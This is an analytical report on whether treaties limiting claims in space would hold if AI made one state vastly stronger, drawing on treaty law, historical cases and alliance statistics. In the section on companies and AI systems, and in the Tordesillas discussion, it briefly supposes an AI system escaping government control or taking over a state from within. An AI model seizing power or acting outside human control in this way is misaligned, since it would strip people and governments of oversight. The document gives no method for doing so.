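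Hungary also argued that Czechoslovakia had broken the treaty first, by building a dam upstream so that it could divert the river without Hungary. The Court held that building the dam was lawful and that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water, five months after Hungary gave notice to end the treaty. On that reasoning, a state that watched a rival assemble a fleet to seize the asteroid belt could not end an agreement for breach until the seizure began, when ending it might be too late to help.

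### Would AI be an exceptional case?

A shift in power alone would probably not let a state leave the Outer Space Treaty. The treaty came out of a rough balance between two superpowers, each afraid of what the other might claim, but most of its parties have never been equal to the leading space powers. That makes it hard to call equality an essential basis of their consent. The duty not to claim the Moon also stays the same however strong a state becomes. A stronger state gives up more by complying, but it doesn't have to do anything new. The collapse of Hungary's political system did not release it from its treaty obligations, so a state would struggle to argue that gaining power should.

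A state might do better by arguing that AI had transformed its obligations. In 1967 the Article VI duty to supervise companies covered a handful of rockets. After the AI transition it might cover billions of machines that build one another and move faster than any official could follow, which could plausibly make the duty "something essentially different". One reply is that AI could also provide many more inspectors. Even if the argument succeeded, the Vienna Convention can confine a plea about one clause to that clause if the rest of the treaty works fairly without it. The state might then be free of the duty to supervise but still have to respect the ban on claiming territory.

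Agreements to share resources are more exposed to a claim that circumstances have changed. In Forethought's example of the United States and China, an equal split would oblige the winner to hand over 5,000 units, 500 times everything it owned at the time of signing, which sounds like a radical transformation. But the two countries would have signed because one of them might end up with nearly everything, so the winner, like Iceland, would be objecting to the event that the deal was about.

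Foreseeing the change therefore weakens the plea and may defeat it. The parties to an early agreement could state in its preamble that they expect AI to make one of them far stronger than the others and intend the terms to apply regardless. The stronger party could still argue that it had foreseen a tenfold change but not a thousandfold one. Article 62 sets no standard for how precisely the parties must have foreseen a change, but the Court's phrase "completely unforeseen" suggests that a rough expectation might be enough to defeat the plea.

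The Outer Space Treaty is less protected against a claim of changed circumstances, because nobody in 1967 was planning for self-replicating factories. But a state that knows about a change and keeps treating a treaty as valid can lose the right to leave because of that change. The Artemis Accords affirm the importance of complying with the Outer Space Treaty, so a country that signs them during an AI boom makes it a little harder to claim later that AI has changed the circumstances. The country could answer that the relevant change hadn't yet happened when it signed.

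Both exceptions in Article 62 might help keep a state bound. A state that gained its lead by violating an AI treaty with the same partners could not then cite that lead as a change of circumstances. A deal that divided the Solar System into zones might also count as establishing a boundary, in which case no state could use changed circumstances to leave it. The boundary argument is weak, though, because boundaries normally separate territories, and under the Outer Space Treaty there are none in space.

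A state that used the plea of changed circumstances would have to notify the other parties and, except in an emergency, wait at least three months for objections. If any party objected, they would have to seek a settlement, and after another twelve months without one, any of them could call for conciliation. Russia followed no such procedure in 1870, when it repudiated the limits on its Black Sea fleet. A state leaving the Outer Space Treaty would not need the plea, because withdrawal under Article XVI is quicker and leaves the other parties nothing to dispute.

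### What a departing state would still owe

Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, leaving a treaty doesn't release a state from duties it would have under international law anyway. If non-appropriation has become customary law, a state that left the Outer Space Treaty still couldn't lawfully claim the Moon.

Many space lawyers think the ban on claiming territory in space, Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, has become customary law. The UN General Assembly declared the rule unanimously in 1963, in almost the same words, more than three years before the treaty. Every state that can launch spacecraft has since joined the treaty, as Haqq-Misra notes, and none has claimed land on another world. The usual way for a state to escape a custom is to show that it objected all along, which would be hard for a state that has accepted the rule for almost sixty years.

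However, nearly all this restraint comes from states that had already promised it by treaty, so it is weak evidence of what they think the law would be without one. There is also some contrary practice. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* records Colombia's 2024 declaration that a segment of the geostationary orbit, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation, belongs to Colombia. One claim that other states ignore doesn't undo a custom, but a claim by the world's strongest country might start to, especially if others joined in.

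The law of the sea changed as states claimed more and more of the waters off their coasts. In a separate opinion in the Iceland case, Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice recalled that around 1960 a state had no generally recognised way to claim exclusive fishing beyond its territorial waters except by agreement. By 1982 a UN convention allowed every coastal state a 200-mile zone.

The United States clearly cares which space rules become customary law. In 2020 President Trump issued an order rejecting the Moon Agreement, and Listner credits that order with stopping the agreement's rules from becoming customary law. He expects the right to own mined resources to become customary law instead. If he is right, a state that left the Outer Space Treaty might still be barred from claiming territory in space but be free to mine asteroids and keep the resources.

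Some lawyers go further and call non-appropriation a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that no treaty can override it. The ban on genocide is the standard example. A rule qualifies only if the international community as a whole accepts that it allows no exceptions. The Outer Space Treaty lets states withdraw, but so does the Genocide Convention, so the exit clause doesn't rule out peremptory status. But governments have rarely described non-appropriation as peremptory, and the International Law Commission left it off the list of examples it adopted in 2022. Supporters of early agreements might not want it to have this status, because it would void a treaty that gave the United States and China sovereignty over half of the Solar System each.

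### Companies and AI systems

Companies can't withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty because they never joined it. Its Article II forbids "national" appropriation and doesn't mention private owners, whereas the Moon Agreement expressly bars companies and individuals from owning the ground or the resources in it. The usual argument that Article II still covers companies is that a company can't hold title to land unless some government recognises it, and a government that did so would itself be appropriating the land. This argument holds as long as companies need governments to recognise and protect what they own.

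A company could also look for a more convenient government. Haqq-Misra describes a company that incorporates in one country and launches from another. The first country would have to supervise the company, and the second would be liable for damage from the launch, so each could blame the other. He also considers a launch from one of the few states outside the treaty, though he expects this would have bad political consequences for everyone involved.

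The law treats an AI system as equipment. Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives the state that registers a space object jurisdiction over it, which is clear enough for a factory launched from Earth. But if that factory builds another from asteroid iron, nobody has launched the second one, and it may not be on any state's register. Article VI might still make a state responsible if the work counted as one of its "national activities", but that would be an odd way to describe the work of machines that no longer took orders from anyone.

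If a company or an AI system took over an existing state from within, the state's treaties would remain in force, because a state remains the same state when its government changes. The new rulers would also inherit the right to withdraw from those treaties. It is less clear whether a new political body would be bound. The International Court of Justice held that Slovakia, which became independent in 1993, had inherited the Danube treaty from Czechoslovakia, but that treaty concerned a particular stretch of river, while a treaty about the whole of space isn't tied to any one territory.

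### What a year's notice is worth

If technology advanced by a century in ten years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely in an intelligence explosion, a one-year notice period would on average contain ten years of ordinary progress. A state that waited to give notice until it was clearly ahead would have to keep complying with the treaty, or break the law, while its opportunities were growing fastest.

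However, a state need not wait to give notice, because the Vienna Convention lets it cancel the notice at any time before it takes effect. A government that thought it might win the race could give notice early and cancel it if the race went badly. Rivals would at least learn its intentions, perhaps while they could still respond. A secret breach or a convenient new reading of Article II would give them no such warning.

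The right to leave could also make it easier for a government to do what a treaty forbids. Judges, officials and allies might refuse to help it break the treaty, but they would have less reason to refuse if it had first given proper notice and waited a year.

An early agreement could close this route by omitting the exit clause or requiring ten years' notice. Another model is the Energy Charter Treaty, which still protects existing investments for twenty years after a state leaves, under a provision discussed in the Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*. A similar clause in a space treaty could keep a limit on claims in force for the same period. A winner that wanted to claim more would then have to break the law openly, and other states could respond with measures that would be harder to justify against a lawful exit.

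Losing the legal argument might not stop a state from leaving. Iceland, which had no navy, lost in the International Court of Justice by fourteen votes to one and kept its 50-mile fishing limit anyway.

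## What happened to earlier agreements when relative power changed sharply?

Once nobody could make them comply, strong states have usually dropped promises that limited their armed forces or their control of territory. They have kept some inconvenient bargains for decades, mostly ones that still benefited them. Agreements have held up better than the famous failures suggest, but no past shift in power was as large and fast as the one AI might cause.

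### Rising powers that had signed nothing

In June 1494, fifteen months after Columbus returned from the Caribbean, Spain and Portugal agreed in the Treaty of Tordesillas to divide the non-Christian world. They drew a line down the Atlantic, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Spain could claim lands to the west of it and Portugal lands to the east. Europeans had seen very little of either half, so the treaty is perhaps the nearest precedent for dividing the Solar System before anyone can reach most of it.

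Spain and Portugal kept the deal fairly well for 256 years, although they never settled where the line ran. The treaty didn't specify how long a league was or which island to measure from, and the joint voyage they had planned to fix the line never took place. When both countries reached the Moluccas, then the only source of cloves, each claimed the islands. In 1529 Portugal paid Spain 350,000 gold ducats to give up its claim. Spain later colonised the Philippines, on Portugal's side of the world, and Portuguese settlers spread far past the line in Brazil. Neither breach ended the arrangement, probably because each country already had what it most wanted, which was the sea route to India for Portugal and most of the Americas for Spain.

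France, England and the Netherlands had never agreed to Spain and Portugal's division of the world outside Europe. Francis I of France reportedly asked to see the clause in Adam's will that denied him a share. Spain destroyed most of an English trading fleet off Mexico in 1568, but it couldn't patrol two oceans, and in 1605 the Dutch began taking the Moluccas from Portugal. The division broke down mainly because power shifted to countries that weren't part of it. A deal between the United States and China would likewise leave out the most powerful actor if that turned out to be an AI system that neither government controlled.

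The rise of China, which was not a party to New START, also helped to end that treaty, the last one limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two countries had already used the one extension it allowed, and its expiry on 5 February 2026 left them without any legally binding limits on their nuclear forces (Woolf, *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, 2026). Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a while. Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ["How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good"], 2026).

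*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the Kremlin was still complaining about the delay in late September. In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), from a Russian state outlet. Woolf had suggested in July that nuclear powers begin by reissuing such statements. The statement may be useful, but it doesn't limit the number of deployed warheads.

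Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, though it said it would respect the limits. Neither Russia nor the United States had to renounce the treaty to be free of it, because it had an end date. A twenty-year space agreement made before the AI transition could likewise lapse if the strongest party declined to renew it.

### Limits on a defeated country

After Russia lost the Crimean War to an alliance led by Britain and France, the Treaty of Paris of 1856 banned warships and naval arsenals from the Black Sea. The ban also applied to the Ottoman Empire, but it hurt Russia more because Russia could no longer defend its southern coast by sea.

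On 31 October 1870, fourteen years after the Treaty of Paris restricted Russia's navy in the Black Sea, the Russian foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, announced that his country no longer considered itself bound by those restrictions. France was losing a war against Prussia, whose leader, Otto von Bismarck, had encouraged Gorchakov because he wanted Russia to stay neutral. British newspapers called for an ultimatum, but Prime Minister Gladstone refused to prepare for war over restrictions that even some British politicians had thought unrealistic from the start.

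Bismarck proposed a conference, which met in London and cancelled the Black Sea clauses in March 1871. Russia joined the other powers in declaring that no state can release itself from a treaty without the others' consent. It also accepted a new rule that let the Ottoman sultan admit friendly foreign warships to the straits in peacetime if he needed them to enforce the rest of the 1856 settlement. Russia got the result it wanted in return for these small concessions, and the other governments had defended the principle that treaties bind.

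Russia's position improved because one of the two main enforcers was losing a war and the other wouldn't fight alone, although Russia itself had not become much stronger since 1856. A space agreement could likewise fail without any state gaining a decisive lead, if the governments willing to defend it fell out or became preoccupied with something else.

The Treaty of Versailles, which the Allies imposed on Germany in 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned conscription and an air force. Germany secretly evaded these limits in the 1920s, partly by training pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. In March 1935 Hitler admitted to having an air force and announced conscription for an army more than five times the permitted size. Britain, France and Italy condemned him, but in June Britain signed a separate agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35% the size of Britain's, which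 was larger than Versailles permitted.

Germany announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer notes in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that Germany, Italy and Japan avoided even the League's mild sanctions by withdrawing.

In 1935 Germany was still militarily weaker than France. It broke the Treaty of Versailles to become strong, and the other powers did not stop it when that would have been easiest. A state that wanted to dominate space might likewise break an agreement early, while its rivals could still stop it but the breach looked too minor to fight over.

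The Black Sea and Versailles limits may be weaker evidence about a deal between equals, because the countries they restricted had accepted them after losing a war. People in those countries saw the terms as a humiliation, and many foreigners came to agree, which made enforcement harder. An agreement that the United States and China negotiated freely would not have that weakness, though it might develop a similar one later if citizens of the stronger country came to feel that an earlier generation had given away their future.

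### The United States and Native American nations

The United States ratified about 370 treaties with Native American nations between 1778 and 1871. In the first, it asked the Delaware for help against Britain. By 1900 the US population had grown from a few million to 76 million, while that year's census counted about 237,000 Native Americans. This is probably the closest historical case to the imbalance of power that sceptics expect from AI.

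In the Medicine Lodge Treaty of 1867, the Kiowa and Comanche gave up most of their land for a reservation in what is now Oklahoma. Under the treaty, any later sale of reservation land was valid only if three-quarters of the adult men signed it. In 1892 federal commissioners proposed an agreement to break up the reservation, give each member a small plot and open the rest to settlers. The Interior Department later counted the signatures and found too few. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf and others also said that interpreters had misled the men who signed.

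Congress approved a version of the agreement in 1900 anyway, and Lone Wolf sued. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could override a treaty with a Native American nation on its own authority. The justices wouldn't look into the fraud allegations because they presumed Congress had acted in good faith. By then settlers had already taken up much of the reservation.

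The United States faced almost no consequences for the breach at the time. The Kiowa could not fight, they had no foreign ally, and the only court open to them was the other party's. Private citizens had often been the first to break such treaties. In the 1870s gold miners entered the Black Hills in large numbers, although an 1868 treaty had reserved the area for the Sioux, and the government took the land instead of removing the miners. A government that struggled to supervise its space companies might likewise face a breach that was already under way and had many supporters.

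Some of these treaties regained force long afterwards, though much too late for the people who had signed them. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million for the Black Hills, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. In 2019 the Court rejected the reasoning of an 1896 decision against the Bannock and ruled for a Crow hunter who relied on an 1868 treaty. A treaty can therefore still have legal effect a century after a breach if the stronger country's courts are willing to enforce it.

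The analogy is imperfect because officials usually justified these breaches by treating Native Americans as wards who did not know their own interests, and few would say that about China. But the United States took the Kiowa reservation because settlers wanted the land, even though the Kiowa posed no military threat by then. This counts against the hope that a very secure winner would be generous.

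### Two bargains with Moscow

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, on the theory that neither side would strike first if both remained vulnerable. Either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. Helfer quotes another legal scholar, Abram Chayes, who observed that the clause left this judgement entirely to the state that wanted to leave.

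By 2001 the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia's economy was about 3% the size of America's at market exchange rates. In December President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing the danger from terrorists and hostile states with missiles. President Putin called the decision a mistake, but the two governments still signed a new agreement to reduce their arsenals the following May. In June, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia said it would no longer follow START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never entered into force.

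Any more serious retaliation came much later. In 2018, sixteen years after the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and blamed the withdrawal for them. Russia might have built some of them regardless. If AI produced a century of progress in ten years, a response that slow would come after space had already been divided.

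In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. In return, Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons left on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up, including about 1,900 strategic warheads. Ukraine probably couldn't have used them right away, because Moscow held the launch codes, but it might eventually have gained control of them. The last warheads went to Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

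Once Ukraine had delivered the warheads, it had nothing left to withhold. The memorandum didn't oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. Russia has suffered sanctions and heavy casualties for its breach, but that happened because Ukrainians fought and other countries chose to arm them. A party that handed over chips or AI models in return for a later share of space would be relying on similar choices. It would do better to hand them over in stages, although that protects it only while it still has something the other side wants.

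### Bargains that stronger states kept

The Svalbard Treaty of 1920 gave Norway sovereignty over a group of Arctic islands but let citizens of every party mine, fish and trade there on equal terms. It also banned naval bases and the use of the islands for war. The Soviet Union, which joined in 1935, was far stronger than Norway and cared about the islands because its northern fleet had to sail past them. In November 1944, with Soviet troops already in northern Norway, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, demanded that Norway scrap the treaty and share control. Norway's parliament refused in 1947, and the Soviet Union dropped the demand.

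Soviet companies kept mining coal on Svalbard throughout the Cold War, and Russia still has a settlement there. Moscow therefore got a lasting presence close to a NATO country without having to defend a conquest. Norway tolerated a Soviet town on its own soil for decades. But in 2023 its Supreme Court ruled that the treaty's equal rights don't extend to the seabed beyond territorial waters, where there are snow crabs and possibly oil. Some other parties reject that reading. States that keep a treaty for a century may still interpret it more narrowly once money is involved.

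The Panama Canal is harder for sceptics to explain. In 1977 the United States agreed to hand over the canal and the strip of land around it by the end of 1999. It could have kept them by force, and in 1989 it invaded Panama and overthrew its ruler, yet it completed the transfer on schedule. By then the canal mattered less to the American navy, whose aircraft carriers no longer fitted through it, and riots in 1964 had shown that keeping it could lead to violence. American ships could still use the canal, and a companion treaty let the United States defend the canal's neutrality indefinitely. In his 2025 inaugural address President Trump promised to take it back, so an agreement can be disputed again even after the stronger state has fully carried it out.

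China's record on Hong Kong is mixed. In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, Britain agreed to return the territory in 1997, and China promised to leave Hong Kong's economic system, freedoms and way of life unchanged for fifty years. Britain's economy was then nearly twice the size of China's, but by 2020 China's was more than five times the size of Britain's.

China largely kept its promises on Hong Kong's currency, customs and low taxes. It also tolerated a free press and large protests for most of the first two decades. In 2017 its foreign ministry described the Sino-British Joint Declaration as a historical document with no practical significance. After huge protests in 2019, China imposed a national security law, under which newspapers closed and the authorities jailed opposition politicians. In 2021 it rewrote the election rules so that only approved candidates could stand.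 Britain accused China of breaking the declaration, which China denies. Britain also offered millions of Hong Kong residents a route to citizenship, and the United States imposed sanctions on some officials.

China seems to have kept the parts of the Sino-British Joint Declaration on Hong Kong that made it money and dropped those that threatened its political control. The declaration had no exit clause and no court to settle disputes. For about twenty years, China kept to it mainly because it wanted Hong Kong to stay rich and calm.

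### What the statistics show

In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds found that allies kept their promises about 75% of the time when war broke out. Earlier studies had put the figure near 25%, partly because they defined a broken promise differently. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) points out that many alliance treaties apply only in specified circumstances, so an ally that stays out of a war may not have promised to join it.

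*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) directly tested whether a shift in power endangers a treaty. It followed 304 two-state alliances that began between 1816 and 1989. Violations ended 105 of them, 75 ended because the members negotiated different obligations, 47 ran their course, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence to an outside power. The other 44 were still in force at the end of 2001 or had been replaced by new alliances with the same main duties.

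For each year of each alliance, Leeds and Savun checked whether either member's share of world military and industrial power had changed by more than 10% since the alliance began. If it had, the risk that the alliance would end early in a given year was 88% higher, holding other factors constant. The risk of violation was about 2.5 times as high after a shift, but the rise in renegotiation was too small to distinguish from chance.

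But alliances between a major and a minor power were 59% less likely to end in violation than alliances between states of similar rank. In the statistical model, each factor multiplies the risk of violation by $e$ raised to its coefficient. The coefficient is 0.934 for a power shift and −0.891 for unequal rank, so together they give

$$e^{0.934-0.891} \approx 1.04$$

An unequal alliance that has been through a power shift therefore has about the same estimated risk as an equal one that hasn't. The calculation assumes that inequality protects an alliance just as well after a shift, which the study didn't test. Inequality protects alliances because a major power typically offers a minor one security and gets bases or political support in return, which it wants to keep. A limit on asteroid mining might give an actor made powerful by AI nothing comparable.

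Other features of the agreements and their members made a difference too:

| Feature of the alliance | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Both members are democracies | 55% lower risk of violation |
| Treaty also covers non-military cooperation | 62% lower risk of violation |
| Legislature or similar body had to ratify it | No significant effect on violation |
| Treaty sets a specific duration | 168% higher chance of renegotiation |
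| Members coordinate their forces in peacetime | 102% higher risk of violation |

Leeds and Savun expected peacetime coordination to make alliances more durable and could not clearly explain why they found the opposite. They also caution that friendly governments may choose different terms from wary ones, so apparent effects of the terms may be due to the friendship instead. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, a later study of alliances between 1919 and 2001, supports the finding on democracies. Non-democracies were more likely to break an alliance early after a new group of supporters came to power, but in democracies such changes had no effect.

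Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from all kinds of multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 such treaties that states concluded after 1945, at least one party had left 191, or 3.5%. The share was 14% for treaties dating from 1945 to 1949, perhaps because they had become obsolete. Helfer concludes that withdrawal is infrequent but more normal than lawyers had assumed. His data do not show whether powerful states leave more often than weak ones.

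A newer dataset, in Schmidt's *Damaged Relations*, puts the rate lower, with 572 unilateral exits between 1945 and 2010 against 74,255 ratifications, or less than 1%. Schmidt counts an exit only if other parties remained bound by the treaty, and the two datasets cover different sets of treaties, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Schmidt also examined the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty, comparing how often other states ratified agreements with it before and after it left. Over the next seven years, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the departing state. States outside the treaty didn't react in the same way. Ratifications on other subjects fell only if the treaty had dealt with security or economics.

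A state that left the Outer Space Treaty to claim territory would probably suffer more than the average withdrawing state, because the treaty concerns both security and economics and nearly every important country belongs to it. Still, losing 7.9% of new agreements would hardly worry a government with a decisive strategic advantage. Schmidt's estimate covers only lawful withdrawal, so it does not show what a state would lose by openly breaching a treaty.

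### How far to trust the record

Historians write more about the treaty that Hitler broke than about the thousands that governments followed, so someone who knew only the famous cases would overestimate how often powerful states break their promises.

The statistics have nearly the opposite problem. Most treaties never ask a powerful state to give up anything it badly wants, so low rates of withdrawal reveal little about how states behave under pressure. Suppose that only 5% of treaties ever gave a party a strong reason to leave, and that in 70% of those cases somebody left. The overall rate would be

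$$0.05 \times 0.70 = 3.5\%$$

which is the share that Helfer found. A much lower rate of leaving under pressure would fit his figure equally well if more treaties had come under pressure. Nobody has a reliable list of the treaties that did.

Governments also avoid signing deals that they expect the other side to break. Fearon imagines a Russian promise of restraint before 1914, but nobody proposed one, so it appears in no dataset. The agreements that exist were therefore relatively promising, and their success rate would probably overstate the prospects of a deal that states signed mainly because advocates pressed for it. In wars, however, attackers have reason to pick targets whose allies look unreliable. The alliances tested in war may therefore be weaker than the rest, and the 75% figure may understate the reliability of alliances in general.

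No statistical study covers a shift as large as the one some people expect from AI. Leeds and Savun tried thresholds between 5% and 30% and got similar results, but they measured only whether a state had passed the threshold, not by how much. The ratio of China's economy to Britain's rose roughly tenfold in 36 years. In Forethought's example of the United States and China, the ratio of the winner's economy to the loser's rises from 1 to 10,000, perhaps within a few years. The Native American case is closer in scale, but it is a single case and the shift took more than a century.

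A larger shift in power might not lead to more breaches. Russia in 1870 had recently faced a hostile alliance and had an undefended coast. A state that no rival could threaten would not have that reason to break a promise, and it could more easily be generous. The Kiowa case suggests that greed can replace fear as a motive, since the United States was in no danger from the people whose land it took, but many of its citizens wanted farms. A winner with the energy of a thousand Earths might have no group at home with a comparable need, or it might have AI-run companies that wanted every asteroid they could reach.

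### What the lasting agreements had in common

The eight cases show some patterns. These are useful mainly as guesses about what to build into an early agreement, because it is easy to find patterns in eight cases whose outcomes are already known.

| Agreement and stronger party | What it still gained by complying | What the promise limited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Sea clauses, Russia | Little | Defence of its own coast | Repudiated after 14 years |
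| Versailles arms limits, Germany | Little | Its whole armed forces | Openly broken after 15 years |
| Medicine Lodge Treaty, United States | Little | Settlement of the reservation | Overridden after 33 years |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, United States | Some Russian restraint | Missile defence | Lawful exit after 30 years |
| Budapest Memorandum, Russia | Little, since Ukraine had disarmed | Use of force against a neighbour | Broken after 19 years |
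| Svalbard Treaty, Soviet Union and Russia | Mines and a foothold | Control of nearby islands | Kept since 1935 |
| Panama Canal treaties, United States | Use of a working canal | Control of the canal | Carried out over 22 years |
| Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, China | A financial centre | Political control of a city | Economic terms largely kept, political terms not |

(Germany and Russia had not yet overtaken their opponents when they broke the first two, but they had become strong enough to get away with it.)

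Whether an agreement keeps benefiting the stronger party seems to matter more than how formal it is. The Versailles limits were part of an elaborate treaty, and the Medicine Lodge Treaty had the Senate's consent, but neither gave the stronger party much reason to comply. In the alliance data, similarly, ratification made no clear difference to violations, while cooperation on other subjects was associated with far fewer of them. Designers of a space agreement might therefore tie its limits to things the stronger party would still want, such as access to launch sites or markets, if they can find any that it couldn't replace using AI.

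States also keep promises longer when the promises leave their security and political control intact. Under the Panama treaties, the United States gave up a valuable canal but kept the right to defend the canal's neutrality. Russia was never likely to accept an undefended Black Sea coast permanently. By this standard, a rule that reserved part of the Solar System for others would be more likely to last than one that required the most powerful actor to let a rival grow as strong as itself.

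Other countries' willingness to respond mattered in nearly every case, and it often depended on events unrelated to the treaty. France's defeat in 1870 freed Russia to reject the limits on its Black Sea fleet, and the support Ukraine received in 2022 surprised many people, apparently including Putin. Lone Wolf had no other country to turn to. An agreement that relies on such support is safer if many states have a direct stake in it, because some may still be able to act when others can't.

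The timing of each side's concessions also matters. Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons within two years in return for an open-ended promise. Panama instead gained authority over the canal in steps while the United States continued to use it. An early agreement on space could also transfer benefits gradually as industry there grew. The weaker party would then lose less from a breach at any one moment, and it would learn sooner whether the stronger one meant to comply.

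## Why do some international institutions outlast the power that built them?

Institutions usually last because they still give their members something that would be hard to replace. Liberal institutionalists, Mearsheimer's main opponents, use this to explain how cooperation can survive the decline of the state that organised it. They accept that states are selfish and that nobody can force a great power to keep its word. But their argument depends on even the strongest state needing the others again, which might no longer be true after the AI transition.

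### Rules that are easier to keep than to make

Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, asked what would happen to the rules of the world economy as the United States lost the dominance it had in the 1950s. After the Second World War, American officials had led efforts to build several regimes. A regime is a set of rules, procedures and expectations that governs one area of relations between states. The trade regime was based on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and the monetary regime on fixed exchange rates and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). If rules only reflect power, both regimes should have decayed as American dominance declined.

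Keohane thinks regimes are useful enough to survive the decline of the power that built them. They make bargaining easier by giving governments a place to meet, a permanent staff and agreed principles, so governments don't have to start from nothing each time a new issue comes up.

Regimes also supply information, and Keohane gives this function the most weight. He compares governments to people buying used cars. A buyer who can't tell a good car from a bad one will offer less for both, so some sales that would have suited both sides never happen. Governments hold back from deals when they can't tell whether a partner will keep its word. A regime gives them standards to judge each other by, and its meetings put their officials in regular contact. Keohane adds that a government that leaks has an advantage, because foreigners can see how committed it is.

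Finally, regimes link issues. Suppose a government is under pressure from its makers of nuts and bolts to restrict imports. If it breaks the trade rules to protect them, other countries may be slower to open their markets to its semiconductors. The restriction might be worthwhile on its own, but not once the government counts its losses elsewhere.

Setting up a regime is hard and usually takes a hegemon or a severe crisis. Because that work is already done for an existing regime, its members may keep it even if they would all prefer somewhat different rules. Keohane points out that if regimes took no effort to build, there would be little reason to have them, since governments could make a new deal whenever a problem arose.

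The record after 1971 supports him in part. That August the United States broke the monetary rules by ending the dollar's link to gold, after tolerating their limits for some years. Fixed exchange rates were gone by 1973, but the IMF survived and took on other work, such as lending to countries in debt crises. Trade held up better. Between the early 1970s and 1983, industrialised countries' exports fell only in the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83, and grew faster than output in every other year. Governments that wanted protection often negotiated "voluntary" limits with exporters, which got round the GATT without openly breaking it. In 1995 the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over the GATT's work.

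So the institutions outlived American dominance, but the rule that most constrained the United States did not. A sceptic about space agreements could fairly say that the loss of that rule is what matters.

Fear of punishment explains little of why governments comply. By the early 1980s they had used the GATT's provisions for retaliation only once, without success. Keohane gives more weight to reputation, since a government that breaks one agreement will find it harder to reach others. Schmidt's data on states that left treaties suggest that these reputational effects are real but modest.

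### When patience is enough

Keohane compares linked issues to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game two states each decide, in every period, whether to keep a deal or break it. Four letters stand for what a state can get in one period:

- $T$, the temptation, if it breaks the deal while the other keeps it
- $R$, the reward, if both keep it
- $P$, the punishment, if both break it and are hostile
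- $S$, the sucker's payoff, if it keeps the deal while the other breaks it

These run from best to worst, so $T > R > P > S$. If the states play only once, each does better by breaking the deal whatever the other does, so both break it and get $P$, although both would prefer $R$.

Repetition can change this. Suppose each state keeps the deal until the other breaks it, and after that never cooperates again. Let $\delta$ be the discount factor, as in Powell's model. A state that always keeps the deal gets $R$ in every period, and one that breaks it gets $T$ once and $P$ from then on. Keeping the deal is at least as good if

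$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \geq T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}$$

which rearranges to

$$\delta \geq \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With $T=5$, $R=3$ and $P=1$, the threshold is $2/4 = 0.5$. A state will keep the deal if it values next year's benefits at least half as much as this year's, which is not very demanding.

If one side grows stronger, hostility hurts it less, so its payoff from mutual hostility rises while everything else stays the same. The last column shows what breaking the deal is worth to a fairly patient state, with a discount factor of 0.9. Keeping the deal is always worth 30 to that state.

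| Stronger side's payoff from mutual hostility ($P$) | Discount factor it needs to keep the deal | Value of breaking the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 23 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 27.5 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 31.1 |
| 3 | No value below 1 is enough | 32 |

When $P$ reaches 2.9, this state breaks a deal that it would have kept at 2.5. At 3, it does as well under hostility as under cooperation, so it loses nothing later by cheating now and will cheat however patient it is. The weaker side may be as patient and honest as before, but it can no longer threaten anything that would deter the cheating.

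The threshold rises slowly at first. If the payoff from hostility doubles from 1 to 2, a moderately patient state will still comply, which may be one reason agreements often survive ordinary shifts in power. If it could be enforced, an agreement that made the parties grow in proportion to one another could stop the payoff from rising towards 3.

The discount factor also has to cover the chance that the two states' dealings will end. If that chance were 45% each year, a discount factor of 0.9 would shrink to $0.9 \times 0.55 = 0.495$, and even the original deal would fail. Keohane expected cooperation mainly where force is of little use, partly because sudden violence could end the game. He also cites the legal scholar Philip Heymann, who observed that reputation keeps a party honest only if others can see what it does and can still retaliate.

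### Why a winner might tie its own hands

Keohane wrote about a hegemon in slow decline. An actor that pulls far ahead through AI would be more like the winner of a great war, which Ikenberry (2000) writes about in *After Victory*.

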